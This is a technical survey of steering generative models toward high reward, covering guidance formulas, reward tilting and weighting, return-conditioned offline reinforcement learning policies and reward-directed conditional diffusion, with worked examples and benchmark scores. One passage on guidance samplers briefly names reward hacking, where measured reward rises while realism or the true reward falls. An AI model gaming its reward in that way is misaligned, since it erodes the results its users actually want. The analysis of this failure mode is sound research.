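# Steering generative models toward high-reward outputs, and when it raises the reward

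## What it means to steer a generator toward high reward

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new outputs that resemble them, such as pictures, sentences, molecules, or the movements of a robot arm. A generative model that chooses actions is called a *policy*. A generative model's outputs are random, so it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. The *base distribution* is the distribution of the model's outputs without steering. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an output is, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein or how highly people rate a picture.

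A model trained on ordinary examples mostly produces ordinary outputs. One remedy is to retrain it to increase the average reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. But changing the strength of this penalty typically requires retraining in full, as Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) point out in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*. Steering methods avoid this by training the model once and letting the user choose how strongly to steer when drawing samples. In *reward conditioning*, the model learns from outputs paired with their rewards, and the user then supplies a *target value*, the desired reward, as an input. In *guidance*, the sampler adds a term at each step that pushes the output toward a label or a higher reward.

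In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) trained policies on actions paired with the reward that followed. Schmidhuber and Srivastava and colleagues developed a closely related algorithm at the same time. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) introduced classifier guidance for image models, building on earlier work that used a classifier's gradients to condition a diffusion model.

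Steering aims to improve the mean reward, which is a weaker goal than maximising it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if one output has the highest reward, the distribution with the highest mean reward produces that output every time. Few people want a generator like that, so the practical goal is to gain as much reward as possible while keeping the outputs realistic and varied.

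### Diffusion sampling and the guidance formula

Many steering methods work on diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives real examples mixed with varying amounts of random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate something, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean output remains. The quantity that directs each step is the *score*,

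$$s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x),$$

where $p_t$ is the density of the data at noise level $t$. The score points toward the region where noisy data are denser, and the network's noise prediction is an estimate of it up to a known negative factor.

A network that also receives a label $c$, say "dog" or "high reward", learns the conditional score $s_t(x \mid c)$. By Bayes' rule, the conditional score minus the unconditional one equals the gradient of $\log p_t(c \mid x)$, the log-probability of the label given the noisy output. Classifier guidance estimates this gradient with a separate classifier that has learned from noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They trained one network and blanked out the label at random for some of the examples, so that it learned both scores. At each sampling step they then used

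$$\tilde{s}_t(x \mid c) = (1+w)\, s_t(x \mid c) - w\, s_t(x).$$

The number $w$ is the *guidance weight*. Setting $w=0$ gives plain conditional sampling, and increasing $w$ exaggerates the difference the label makes. If the formula applied to clean outputs only, it would correspond to the density $p(x \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, which favours outputs that clearly match the label.

Papers use different conventions for the guidance weight. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) write the same rule as the unconditional score plus a weight times the conditional score minus the unconditional score. The textbook-style survey *Generative Models* (2026) also uses this convention. A weight of 0 ignores the label, 1 gives plain conditional sampling, and only values above 1 exaggerate the label's effect. A weight of 3 in this convention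 corresponds to a weight of 2 in Ho and Salimans' formula.

### Three distributions to aim at

To illustrate the possible aims, suppose each output is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the reward is the number itself. The mean reward of this base distribution is then 0. Each training label equals the reward plus a normal error with standard deviation 0.5.

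The *conditional distribution* given a target value $a$ is the distribution of outputs whose label equals $a$. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for normal data, which here yields a mean of $a/(1+0.25) = 0.8a$ and a variance of $1 - 1/1.25 = 0.2$. A user who asks for 2 therefore gets 1.6 on average. High outputs are rare, so a label of 2 tends to come from a somewhat lower output plus a positive error. A user who asks for −1 gets −0.8 on average, which is worse than not steering.

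The *reward-tilted distribution* multiplies the base density by the exponential of a constant times the reward and then normalises:

$$p_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta r(x)}.$$

In the example, $e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{\beta x}$ is proportional to $e^{-(x-\beta)^2/2}$, so tilting with $\beta = 1$ shifts the mean of the normal distribution from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1. This is a special case of a result in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), which states that for an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal, a suitably linear reward only shifts a parameter. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* derives the tilted distribution as the unique one that maximises mean reward minus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution has moved from the base.

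The *reward-weighted distribution* multiplies the base density by the reward itself, $p(x)\,r(x)/\mathbb{E}_p[r]$. Jiao and colleagues use it to build a guidance term, and learn the distribution's score by multiplying each example's training loss by its reward. The reward must be positive, which rules out the toy reward because it is negative for half the outputs. One fix is to replace each reward with its percentile rank, a number between 0 and 1. The weighted distribution is then the distribution of the better of two draws from $p$, with a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68 on the original scale.

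| What the sampler aims at | Mean reward in the example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional distribution, target $a$ | $0.8a$ | 0.2 |
| Tilted distribution, constant $\beta$ | $\beta$ | 1 |
| Weighted distribution, reward recoded as rank | 0.56 | 0.68 |

These aims overlap more than they appear to in the table. Kumar and colleagues show that a tilted distribution is a mixture of the original conditional distributions, with only the distribution of target values tilted. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the target values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1.25 and variance 1.25. Conditioning on each draw then produces samples with the tilted distribution's mean of 1 and variance of 1. The variance of 0.2 therefore comes from fixing a single target.

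Weighting outputs by reward is also a form of conditioning. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each run of a task "success" with probability equal to its reward. If a generator's outputs are labeled the same way, those marked "success" follow the reward-weighted distribution exactly.

### When the mean reward has to rise

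Tilting and weighting both multiply the base density by some non-negative function $g$ of the reward that never decreases as the reward grows. Any such reweighting changes the mean reward by

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathbb{E}_p[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p\big(r,\, g(r)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_p[g(r)]},$$

where $p$ is the base distribution and $q$ the reweighted one. The covariance cannot be negative. To see this, draw two outputs independently from the base. Whichever has the higher reward also has a weight at least as high, so the product of the two differences, $(r-r')(g(r)-g(r'))$, is never below zero, and its average is exactly twice the covariance. Frans and colleagues prove the result in this way and apply it to policies. The gain is strictly positive unless the weight is effectively constant over the rewards that the base model produces.

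The size of the gain depends on how much the reward varies. Under tilting, the mean reward grows with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current tilted distribution, and *BRAT* (2026) writes the total gain as the integral of that variance. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that the KL divergence from the base also grows, at a rate of $\beta$ times the same variance. In the toy example the variance stays at 1, so the gain is $\beta$ and the divergence is $\beta^2/2$. Doubling $\beta$ therefore doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence.

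The relative gain from weighting is the squared ratio of the reward's standard deviation to its mean, which can be tiny. Russo considers a choice between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, starting from a policy that picks each half the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, about 1% of the available improvement. Exact reweighting is therefore guaranteed not to lower the expected reward, but it may barely raise it.

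Conditioning on a target value $a$ has no such guarantee. It multiplies the base density by the probability that an output would receive the label $a$. If label errors are normal, this weight is a bell curve in the reward, centred on $a$. The weight falls as the reward rises past $a$, so outputs that are better than requested lose probability. Also, if targets are drawn from the distribution of labels in the data, the conditional distributions average to the base distribution. So if some targets raise the mean reward, others must lower it.

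A target above the base mean can still lower the reward. Suppose one output in ten has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, with the same label error as before. The base mean is 0.1, but conditioning on a label of 0.3 cuts the mean reward to just under 0.05, because an output with reward 0 is more likely to get that label than an output with reward 1. In this case, every target below 0.5 lowers the mean reward.

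Asking for a label of *at least* $a$ restores the guarantee if the label errors have the same distribution for every output, because better outputs are then always more likely to reach $a$. The guarantee fails again when the labels vary more for some outputs than for others. Russo gives an example with 100 actions, of which 99 average 0.5 but vary between extremes, while one reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds single out the reliable action and do much better than plain reward weighting. Very high thresholds favour the volatile actions, which occasionally give almost 1, and the average reward falls below its starting value.

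### Three questions about any steered model

The discussion so far covers the distribution a method targets, and assumes exact samples and an exact reward. Real systems have neither, so there are three things to check when a method is reported to raise the reward.

With exact tilting or weighting, the distribution aimed at has a mean reward at least as high as the base distribution's. With a target value, whether the mean reward is higher depends on the target, the label noise and the shape of the base distribution.

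Guidance can miss the intended distribution even when both scores are exact. In the toy example with target 2 and $w = 1$, the density $p(x \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)^w$ has mean 1.78 and variance 0.11. Running the guidance formula through the deterministic form of diffusion sampling, which adds no fresh noise along the way, gives mean 2.12 and variance 0.04. The outputs overshoot the target and bunch together because combining the scores separately at each noise level is not the same as combining the clean densities and then adding noise. Samplers that aim at the tilted distribution also rely on approximations, and Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, trace *reward hacking* (raising the measured reward in ways that reduce realism, variety or the true reward) to one of these approximations.

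Learned scores are also subject to *distribution shift*, the difference between the training data and the outputs that steering produces. A target of 5 in the toy example should give a mean of 4, but only about four labels in a million are that high, so a trained network would have almost no examples to learn from. For policies, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls conditioning on a return far above the data "an extrapolation request", where a return is the sum of rewards over one run of a task. The result may be an *off-support sample*, an output outside the region where the training data lie.

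The *true reward* is the quantity the user wants. The sampler usually works with a *learned reward*, a model's estimate of the true reward from labelled data. The covariance argument guarantees only that the reward used to set the weights won't fall. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that when a learned reward sets the weights, the change in true reward equals the covariance between the true reward and the normalised weights, which can be positive or negative. Suppose both rewards are jointly normal under the base distribution, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Tilting by the learned reward with constant 1 then raises the learned reward by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. If the correlation were −0.5, the learned reward would still rise by 1, but the true reward would fall by 0.5.

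## Policies conditioned on a high return

Reward-conditioned policies were first trained on data they gathered themselves while learning. Later work applied the idea to *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced those runs, such as a person, an older controller or a mixture of several. It is the base distribution here, and a model can reproduce it by imitating all the recordings (*behavioural cloning*). Conditioning on a high return is worthwhile if it earns more reward than behavioural cloning does. The recordings contain actual rewards rather than a model's estimates, so a flawed learned reward is usually not the cause when these policies fail.

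### From recorded runs to a requested return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated a run as a sequence to continue, as a language model continues a text. For each step they computed the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run. They then listed the return-to-go, state and action of each step in order. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, reads the most recent steps (30 in most of their Atari games) and learns to predict the recorded action.

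To use the trained policy, the user supplies a starting state and sets the first return-to-go to the target value. The network outputs an action, the environment returns a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target. If the target is 100 and the first action yields a reward of 3, the target at the next step is 97.

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) showed that the transformer isn't necessary, by getting comparable scores from a small two-layer network whose only inputs are the current state and the average reward wanted over the rest of the run. The paper compares several methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs. The table gives their average scores for three simulated robots that run or hop, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a *value-based* method, which means it estimates how much return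 each action leads to. It keeps these estimates low for actions that are rare in the data.

| Source of the recorded runs | Cloning all runs | Cloning the best 10% | RvS | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| One mediocre policy | 56.9 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Training history of a mediocre policy | 26.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
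| Mediocre and expert policies, mixed | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.0 | 100.8 | 99.1 |

RvS gained about 30 points over plain behavior cloning when the data mixed good and bad runs, but only about 1 point when all the runs came from one mediocre policy. This fits the covariance argument, because there is little to select when returns barely vary. Cloning the best tenth of the runs did about as well as conditioning, so most of the gain on these tasks seems to come from picking out good runs.

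Conditioning has a clearer advantage over filtering when data are scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the available data, Chen and colleagues' conditioned policy scored 267.5. A policy that cloned all of that data scored 138.9, and one that cloned only the best tenth of it scored 28.5. A conditioned policy can learn how the game works from bad runs, which filtering discards.

The gain can also be large. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent must pick up a key, cross an empty room and reach a door. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random runs, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%.

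### The policy as reweighted behaviour

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training recovers the exact distribution of actions given the state and the return. Bayes' rule then gives the policy as

$$\pi_f(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\beta(g = f(s) \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g = f(s) \mid s)},$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $\beta$ the behaviour policy, $g$ the return-to-go and $f(s)$ the target in state $s$. An action becomes more likely if it led to the target return more often than the behaviour policy's actions did on average.

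An action's weight depends on how often it produced one particular return, not on its average return. The weight also depends on the later choices, all made by the *behaviour policy*, so an excellent first move gets little weight if that policy usually followed it with poor choices.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, used this formula to work out when such a policy delivers the return requested. "Return-conditioned supervised learning" is their name for the family that includes Decision Transformer and RvS. Suppose runs last $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

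- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with probability at least $\alpha$.
- **Near-deterministic dynamics.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistent conditioning.** The target falls at each step by exactly the reward received.

The mean return $J(\pi_f)$ then falls short of the average target by at most

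$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

For runs of 10 steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 if one run in ten achieves the target. If only one run in a thousand does, the bound is about 100, which guarantees nothing. A little randomness is therefore tolerable when the target return is common, but it can cause a large shortfall when the target is rare.

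If nothing is random after the starting state, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy achieves its target return exactly. Conditioning on any return that appears in the data and exceeds the behaviour policy's average therefore raises the mean return, and conditioning on the best achievable return gives an optimal policy. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that these assumptions are strictly stronger than those value-based methods need.

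Later theory extends the result to policies that repeatedly collect new runs and retrain on them. Štrupl, Szehr and Faccio (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, prove that these policies behave near-optimally, though their proof still requires the environment to be close enough to deterministic.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) allow continuous rewards in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, so every run may have a different return. In their theorem, the gap between target and actual return has two main parts, a small bias and a smooth random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. They also tested policies that take a second target, for safety costs. Actual costs overshot the target on some tasks and fell well below it on others. To correct this,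 they choose the targets through cautious trials in the real environment, which gives up part of the appeal of learning offline.

### When a high return was luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two one-step examples that show what randomness does. Both use $\epsilon = 0.1$ here.

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses equally often between a safe action that always gives a return of 0.9 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its mean return is 0.5. Only the gamble ever returns 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles, and its mean return is 0.1. The network reproduces the conditional distribution exactly, but that distribution has a lower mean return than the behaviour policy. Conditioning on a return of 0.9 would have selected the safe action every time.

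A better choice of target isn't always available. Suppose both actions pay either 1 or 0. The good action pays 1 with probability 0.9, but the behaviour policy takes it only a tenth of the time. The bad action pays 1 with probability 0.1. The behaviour policy's mean return is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

The two terms are equal, so each action accounts for half of the successes. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. That is a big improvement on 0.18, but always taking the good action would earn 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the data, earns about 0.11.

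When the reward can only be 0 or 1, conditioning on a reward of 1 is the same as conditioning on success, so the mean reward could not fall here as it did in the example of the safe action and the gamble.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed the same failure in trained networks. In their gambling task the behaviour policy picks each of three actions a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the runs that earned 1, a third took this gamble, so an exact conditional policy averages

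$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The trained Decision Transformer's best score with any target was −0.02. More data doesn't fix this problem. On a simplified version of the game 2048, the return-conditioned policy did no better when trained on all 5 million frames than on 5% of them. Paster and colleagues argue that the problem had gone unnoticed because the standard benchmarks, Atari games and simulated robots, are deterministic or nearly so.

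### When good runs are too rare

Removing the randomness doesn't remove every problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of a run. The first action leads down one of two branches:

- On the better branch, the right action pays 1 per step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time.
- On the worse branch, the right action pays 0.5 per step, and the behaviour policy takes it 50% of the time.

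One wrong action on either branch ends the rewards. To collect a return of $k$, the behaviour policy must make $k$ right choices in a row on the better branch, with probability proportional to $0.1^k$, or $2k$ on the worse branch, with probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. A moderate return is therefore evidence for the worse branch. Conditioning on a return of 5 favours that branch by a factor of $2.5^5$, or nearly 100.

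Only a target return above $H/2$ identifies the better branch, because the worse branch cannot return more than $H/2$. But the behaviour policy achieves a return that high in at most about one in $10^{H/2}$ runs, which is one in ten billion when there are $H = 20$ steps.

A value-based method avoids this by using *dynamic programming*, which computes an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The data must include each useful action in each state, but those actions don't all have to occur in the same run.

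For the same reason, return-conditioned policies struggle at *stitching*, which means combining good parts of different runs. Suppose the training data consists of two-step runs. Some start in state A and earn 0, and those that reach state B have the wrong action there. Others start in state C, go to B, have the right action there and earn 1. Together the runs include examples of getting from A to B and of earning 1 from B. But every recorded return from A is 0, so the policy has no examples of earning 1 from A. If it is given a target of 0 at A instead, the target is still 0 when it reaches B, so it picks the wrong action there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes stitching as a limitation of these models.

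To see whether neural networks escape these limits by generalising, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained them on a simulated point moving in a plane. The goal lay in the centre, and the recorded runs were random walks that drifted toward the top right. The reward took three forms:

- When the reward rose smoothly toward the goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as IQL (implicit Q-learning), a value-based method.
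- When only the goal paid, they had difficulty.
- When a ring around the goal cost 1 per step, they never reached a positive return. A random walk that found the goal usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so hardly any recorded run had a positive total.

A second set of point-mass tasks tested stitching. RvS nearly matched the value-based methods on an easy version, apparently because imitating the usual behaviour led the point to places from which some recorded runs reached the goal. Once the researchers added runs that led elsewhere, RvS did no better than cloning the best runs. Decision Transformer failed even on the easy version. It conditions on the whole history, and no recorded run with that history had gone on to the goal.

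Value-based methods also did better on most of the D4RL datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, by the widest margin when a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. None of these tasks had random dynamics, so luck cannot explain the difference. The main exception was a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen with a robot hand, where Decision Transformer did best and one of the value-based methods became unstable. With 5,000 expert runs of the same task, the value-based methods recovered.

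### Asking for more than the best recorded run

Users of these methods often want a policy that does better than anything in the data, just as people who design molecules and proteins often want designs better than any in theirs. When a return never occurs in the data, the formula for the reweighted policy divides zero by zero, so the policy's behavior depends on how the network extrapolates.

A policy can miss its target return even within the range of the training data, if the data has a gap there. Emmons and colleagues trained RvS on a mixture of mediocre and expert walking runs. A target of 100 produced a return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105. The policy could imitate the mediocre runs or the expert runs, but nothing in between. They had to tune the target for each task, and the RvS scores in the table above depend on that tuning.

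Early results conflicted on what happens when the target return is higher than the best return in the data. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer could sometimes exceed that best return, for instance on the Atari game Seaquest. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the achieved return followed the target up to about the best return in the data but could drop sharply at higher targets.

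The drop depended on both the data and the network. On a simulated walker, RvS still performed well when the data contained plenty of good runs, but its performance collapsed when most runs were poor. Decision Transformer's performance stayed level in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar targets did not affect its actions, which is possible because the target and the state enter as separate tokens. When they merged the two into one token, performance fell at high targets, as predicted. Decision Transformer therefore seems to be stable because impossibly high targets don't affect its actions.

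Their remedy has two parts. The first makes training favour runs with high returns. They sort the runs into 20 bins by return and choose a bin with probability proportional to

$$\frac{f}{f+\lambda}\, e^{-(r^\star - \bar r)/\kappa},$$

where $f$ is the bin's share of the runs, $\bar r$ its average return and $r^\star$ the best return in the data. The constant $\kappa$ controls how strongly training favours good runs, and $\lambda$ limits the influence of bins that hold very few.

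The second part applies to the top 5% of runs. It raises each run's target by a random amount, always past the best return in the data, but still trains the policy to take the recorded action. When given a target that high, the policy then imitates the best runs it has seen.

When the target was always an expert's return, the remedy raised RvS's average score over nine D4RL datasets from 64.6 to 76.5 and Decision Transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9. CQL averaged 80.6. More than 60% of the RvS gain came from two HalfCheetah datasets on which the original policy had collapsed. On one of them, the remedy raised the score from −0.4 to 40.4. The remedy mostly prevents such collapses and doesn't make the return keep rising with the target.

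### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues also worked out which targets a policy can meet reliably in a random environment, where a target can be any property of a run, such as its return or its final state. They prove that a policy meets the target every time if and only if conditioning on that property leaves the probabilities of the environment's responses unchanged. Conditioning on a high return usually changes them, because a gamble appears to win every time if only the winning runs are counted.

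Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a label that luck does not affect:

1. One network sorts runs into clusters. Its training penalises clusters that help a second network predict how the environment will respond, and rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions.
2. A third network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy learns from actions paired with these averages instead of the returns of individual runs.

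In the example where the good action pays 1 with probability 0.9, ideal clustering would separate the two actions and label them 0.9 and 0.1. A policy conditioned on 0.9 would then always select the good action, and the mean return would be 0.9 instead of 0.5.

ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task. On 2048, where a win gives a reward of 1, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.57 for return conditioning and 0.70 for CQL. But the clustering requires a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that this kind of adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. The labels are also learned estimates, so their errors can affect the policy. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists other ways to handle randomness, including conditioning on an action's advantage.

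### Choosing a new target at every state

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, address stitching with a method called R²CSL. At each step, it sets the target to the highest return-to-go that any recorded run achieved from the current state, instead of subtracting the reward received from the previous target. In the example with states A, B and C, the target is 0 at A and 1 at B. The policy reaches B half the time and then chooses correctly, so its mean return is 0.5 instead of 0.

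Liu and colleagues prove that this policy is at least as good as any that keeps its targets consistent. Their proof assumes a deterministic environment, and the result fails without that assumption. In the choice between a certain return of 0.9 and a gamble that occasionally returns 1, the highest recorded return is 1, so R²CSL would always gamble and average 0.1. An ordinary policy with a target of 0.9 would get 0.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in random environments and leave the problem open.

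A separate result for learning from a limited number of runs assumes that the best recorded return from each state is not too rare, and that the new policy doesn't visit states far more often than the behaviour policy did. The error then shrinks with the fourth root of the number of runs, apart from a term that depends on how well the network can fit the data.

They go further by relabelling the data. At each step of a run, a pass replaces the return-to-go with the reward at that step plus the best return known from the next state, if that sum is higher. This update is very close to dynamic programming. In the example, one pass raises the label on the A-to-B move from 0 to 1, and the policy then earns 1 every time. With deterministic dynamics, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy takes.

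R²CSL estimates the best return as a high percentile of the recorded returns, and the right percentile depends on the data. In a small maze task where 10% of the runs showed the way to the goal, the 95th percentile worked and the 85th failed. When only 1% of the runs showed the way, R²CSL had to use the 99th percentile.

R²CSL averaged 66.9 over nine D4RL datasets for simulated robots, while RvS averaged between 54.5 and 58.2 at three fixed target returns. Emmons and colleagues' RvS averaged 71.7 on the same datasets with a tuned target, although the implementations differ. R²CSL's main benefit over RvS may be that the user doesn't have to tune the target. Adding R²CSL to Decision Transformer raised the average from 74.7 to about 76.5.

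The gains were much smaller where stitching matters most. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, R²CSL scored at most 0.5 out of 100 with RvS and 3.4 with Decision Transformer. These experiments used the basic method, without repeated relabelling. When Liu and colleagues added a learned value function, the score rose to about 50.

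## A diffusion model given a target reward

Return-conditioned policies learn from runs with recorded rewards, but in many design problems most examples have no reward label. A protein lab may have a huge collection of structures but measurements for only a few of them, because measuring is slow and expensive. Yuan and colleagues worked out how to give a diffusion model a target reward in this situation, and derived a bound on how far the average true reward can fall short of that target.

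### Turning a few labels into many

Their method starts with two datasets from the same distribution. The small one has $n_2$ examples with noisy reward labels, and the large one has $n_1$ examples without labels. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model $\hat f$ to the labelled examples. The main analysis uses ridge regression, which fits a linear model by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.
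2. Apply the reward model to every unlabelled example and store the prediction, plus a little normal noise, as that example's reward. This step is called *pseudo-labelling*.
3. Train a diffusion model on the pseudo-labelled examples, so that it learns the conditional score for each reward value.
4. Supply the target value $a$ and run the sampler, stopping slightly before the noise level reaches zero, because the score is hard to estimate there.

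Step 2 adds noise only to make the proof easier. The noise slightly lowers the average learned reward, as label noise did in the earlier toy example, where a target of $a$ gave an average of $0.8a$. Yuan and colleagues set the variance of this noise to $1/D$ for outputs with $D$ coordinates. With $D = 64$ and a learned reward whose variance is 1, exact conditional samples for a target of 5 have an average learned reward of 4.92.

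So pseudo-labels remove most of the shrinkage, because the reward model averages out much of the noise in the individual labels. But the sampler is then conditioned on a high *learned* reward, and mistakes in the reward model affect every sample.

### The gap between the target and the result

Let $\hat P_a$ be the distribution of the samples that the trained model produces for target $a$, and $f^*$ the true reward. Yuan and colleagues define the gap as

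$$\mathrm{Gap}(a) = a - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \hat P_a}[f^*(x)].$$

To bound it, Yuan and colleagues assume every training example lies in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the example has coordinates. An example $x$ with $D$ coordinates equals $Az$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ is a hidden vector of only $d$ numbers, the *latent variable*, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero. Real data also seem to have far fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. The paper cites an estimate of at most 43 for ImageNet, a large photo collection, although a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. But a flat subspace is a simplification, since realistic images need not lie in one.

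They also assume that the true reward has two parts:

$$f^*(x) = g^*(x_\parallel) + h^*(x_\perp).$$

Here $x_\parallel$ is the part of the output within the subspace and $x_\perp$ the part outside it. The function $g^*$ is linear, and $h^*$ is a penalty for leaving the subspace. In protein design, the penalty stands for the risk that a sequence unlike any natural protein won't be stable.

Write $P_a$ for the exact conditional distribution given a pseudo-label of $a$. Ignoring the small shrinkage from the pseudo-label noise, the gap satisfies

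$$\mathrm{Gap}(a) \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_a}\big|\hat f - g^*\big|}_{\text{reward-estimation error}} + \underbrace{\big|\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[g^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[g^*]\big|}_{\text{diffusion error in the subspace}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}\big|h^*(x_\perp)\big|}_{\text{loss from leaving it}}.$$

The absolute value around $h^*$ fixes a sign problem in the papers. In their preprint, Yuan and colleagues assume that $h^*$ is zero on the subspace and never decreases with distance from it. Taken literally, this means that leaving the subspace could only raise the reward, which contradicts their own explanation. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an extended journal version, corrects the assumption so that $h^*$ is never positive. But it still adds the average of $h^*$ to the bound, so a larger penalty would make the guarantee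 stronger. Under the papers' definitions, the average should be subtracted, and because it is negative, subtracting it widens the gap.

### How the errors grow with the target

The reward-estimation error has the same form as the regret of an *off-policy bandit*. A bandit is a decision problem in which each choice reveals only its own reward, and "off-policy" means that the data come from a different way of choosing. Regret is the reward lost by relying on estimates from those data. Here the labelled examples are the recorded choices, and the outputs requested with target $a$ are the new ones. With high probability, the error is at most

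$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_a\big)}\cdot O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log n_2}{n_2}}\right),$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ describes how widely the labelled examples spread in each direction and $\Sigma_a$ does the same for the requested outputs. The trace is large when the requested outputs extend far in directions that the labels barely cover.

If the latent coordinates are independent standard normals, the trace is about $a^2 + d - 1$. With $d = 16$, its square root is 4 for a target of $a = 1$, 5.6 for $a = 4$ and 16.5 for $a = 16$. The error therefore grows slowly at first and then roughly in proportion to the target. The number of coordinates $D$ doesn't appear, because the labelled examples all lie in the subspace.

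For the diffusion error within the subspace, Yuan and colleagues derive a bound of order

$$S(a)\cdot a\cdot\left(\frac{d^2D + D^2d}{n_1}\right)^{1/6}.$$

The *distribution-shift coefficient* $S(a)$ compares the score network's error on examples with pseudo-label $a$ to its error on all the training data. A value of 3 means the root-mean-square error is three times as large at the target.

Yuan and colleagues estimate this coefficient for the special case where the covariance of the latent variable is known and the learned subspace lines up with the true one without any rotation. In this case, $S(a)$ is at most of order $\max(a, d)$. This limit is constant for targets below $d$, so doubling the target doubles the error bound. Once the target exceeds $d$, the limit grows in proportion to it, and doubling the target quadruples the error bound. They describe this as a phase shift between good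 and very poor coverage by the training data.

But the error bound turns quadratic earlier, when the target reward $a$ passes $\sqrt d$ rather than $d$. The proof first derives $\max(a, \sqrt d)$, then replaces $\sqrt d$ with the larger $d$. In a model with 16 latent dimensions, the change comes at a target of about 4 rather than 16. The threshold also makes geometric sense. With independent standard normal coordinates, a typical latent vector has length $\sqrt d$, and asking for reward $a$ adds a component of length $a$ in the direction that raises the predicted reward. Once $a$ passes $\sqrt d$, that component is the larger one, and the output lies farther out than almost anything in the training data.

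"Good coverage" also overstates how well the data cover rewards below that point. A reward of 4 is four standard deviations above the mean, and only about 3 in 100,000 training examples have a reward that high. The bound stays moderate because, for normal data, the score is linear in both the noisy output and the label. A network with the right linear form can therefore learn the score from ordinary examples and extrapolate correctly, but a general network is not guaranteed to do so.

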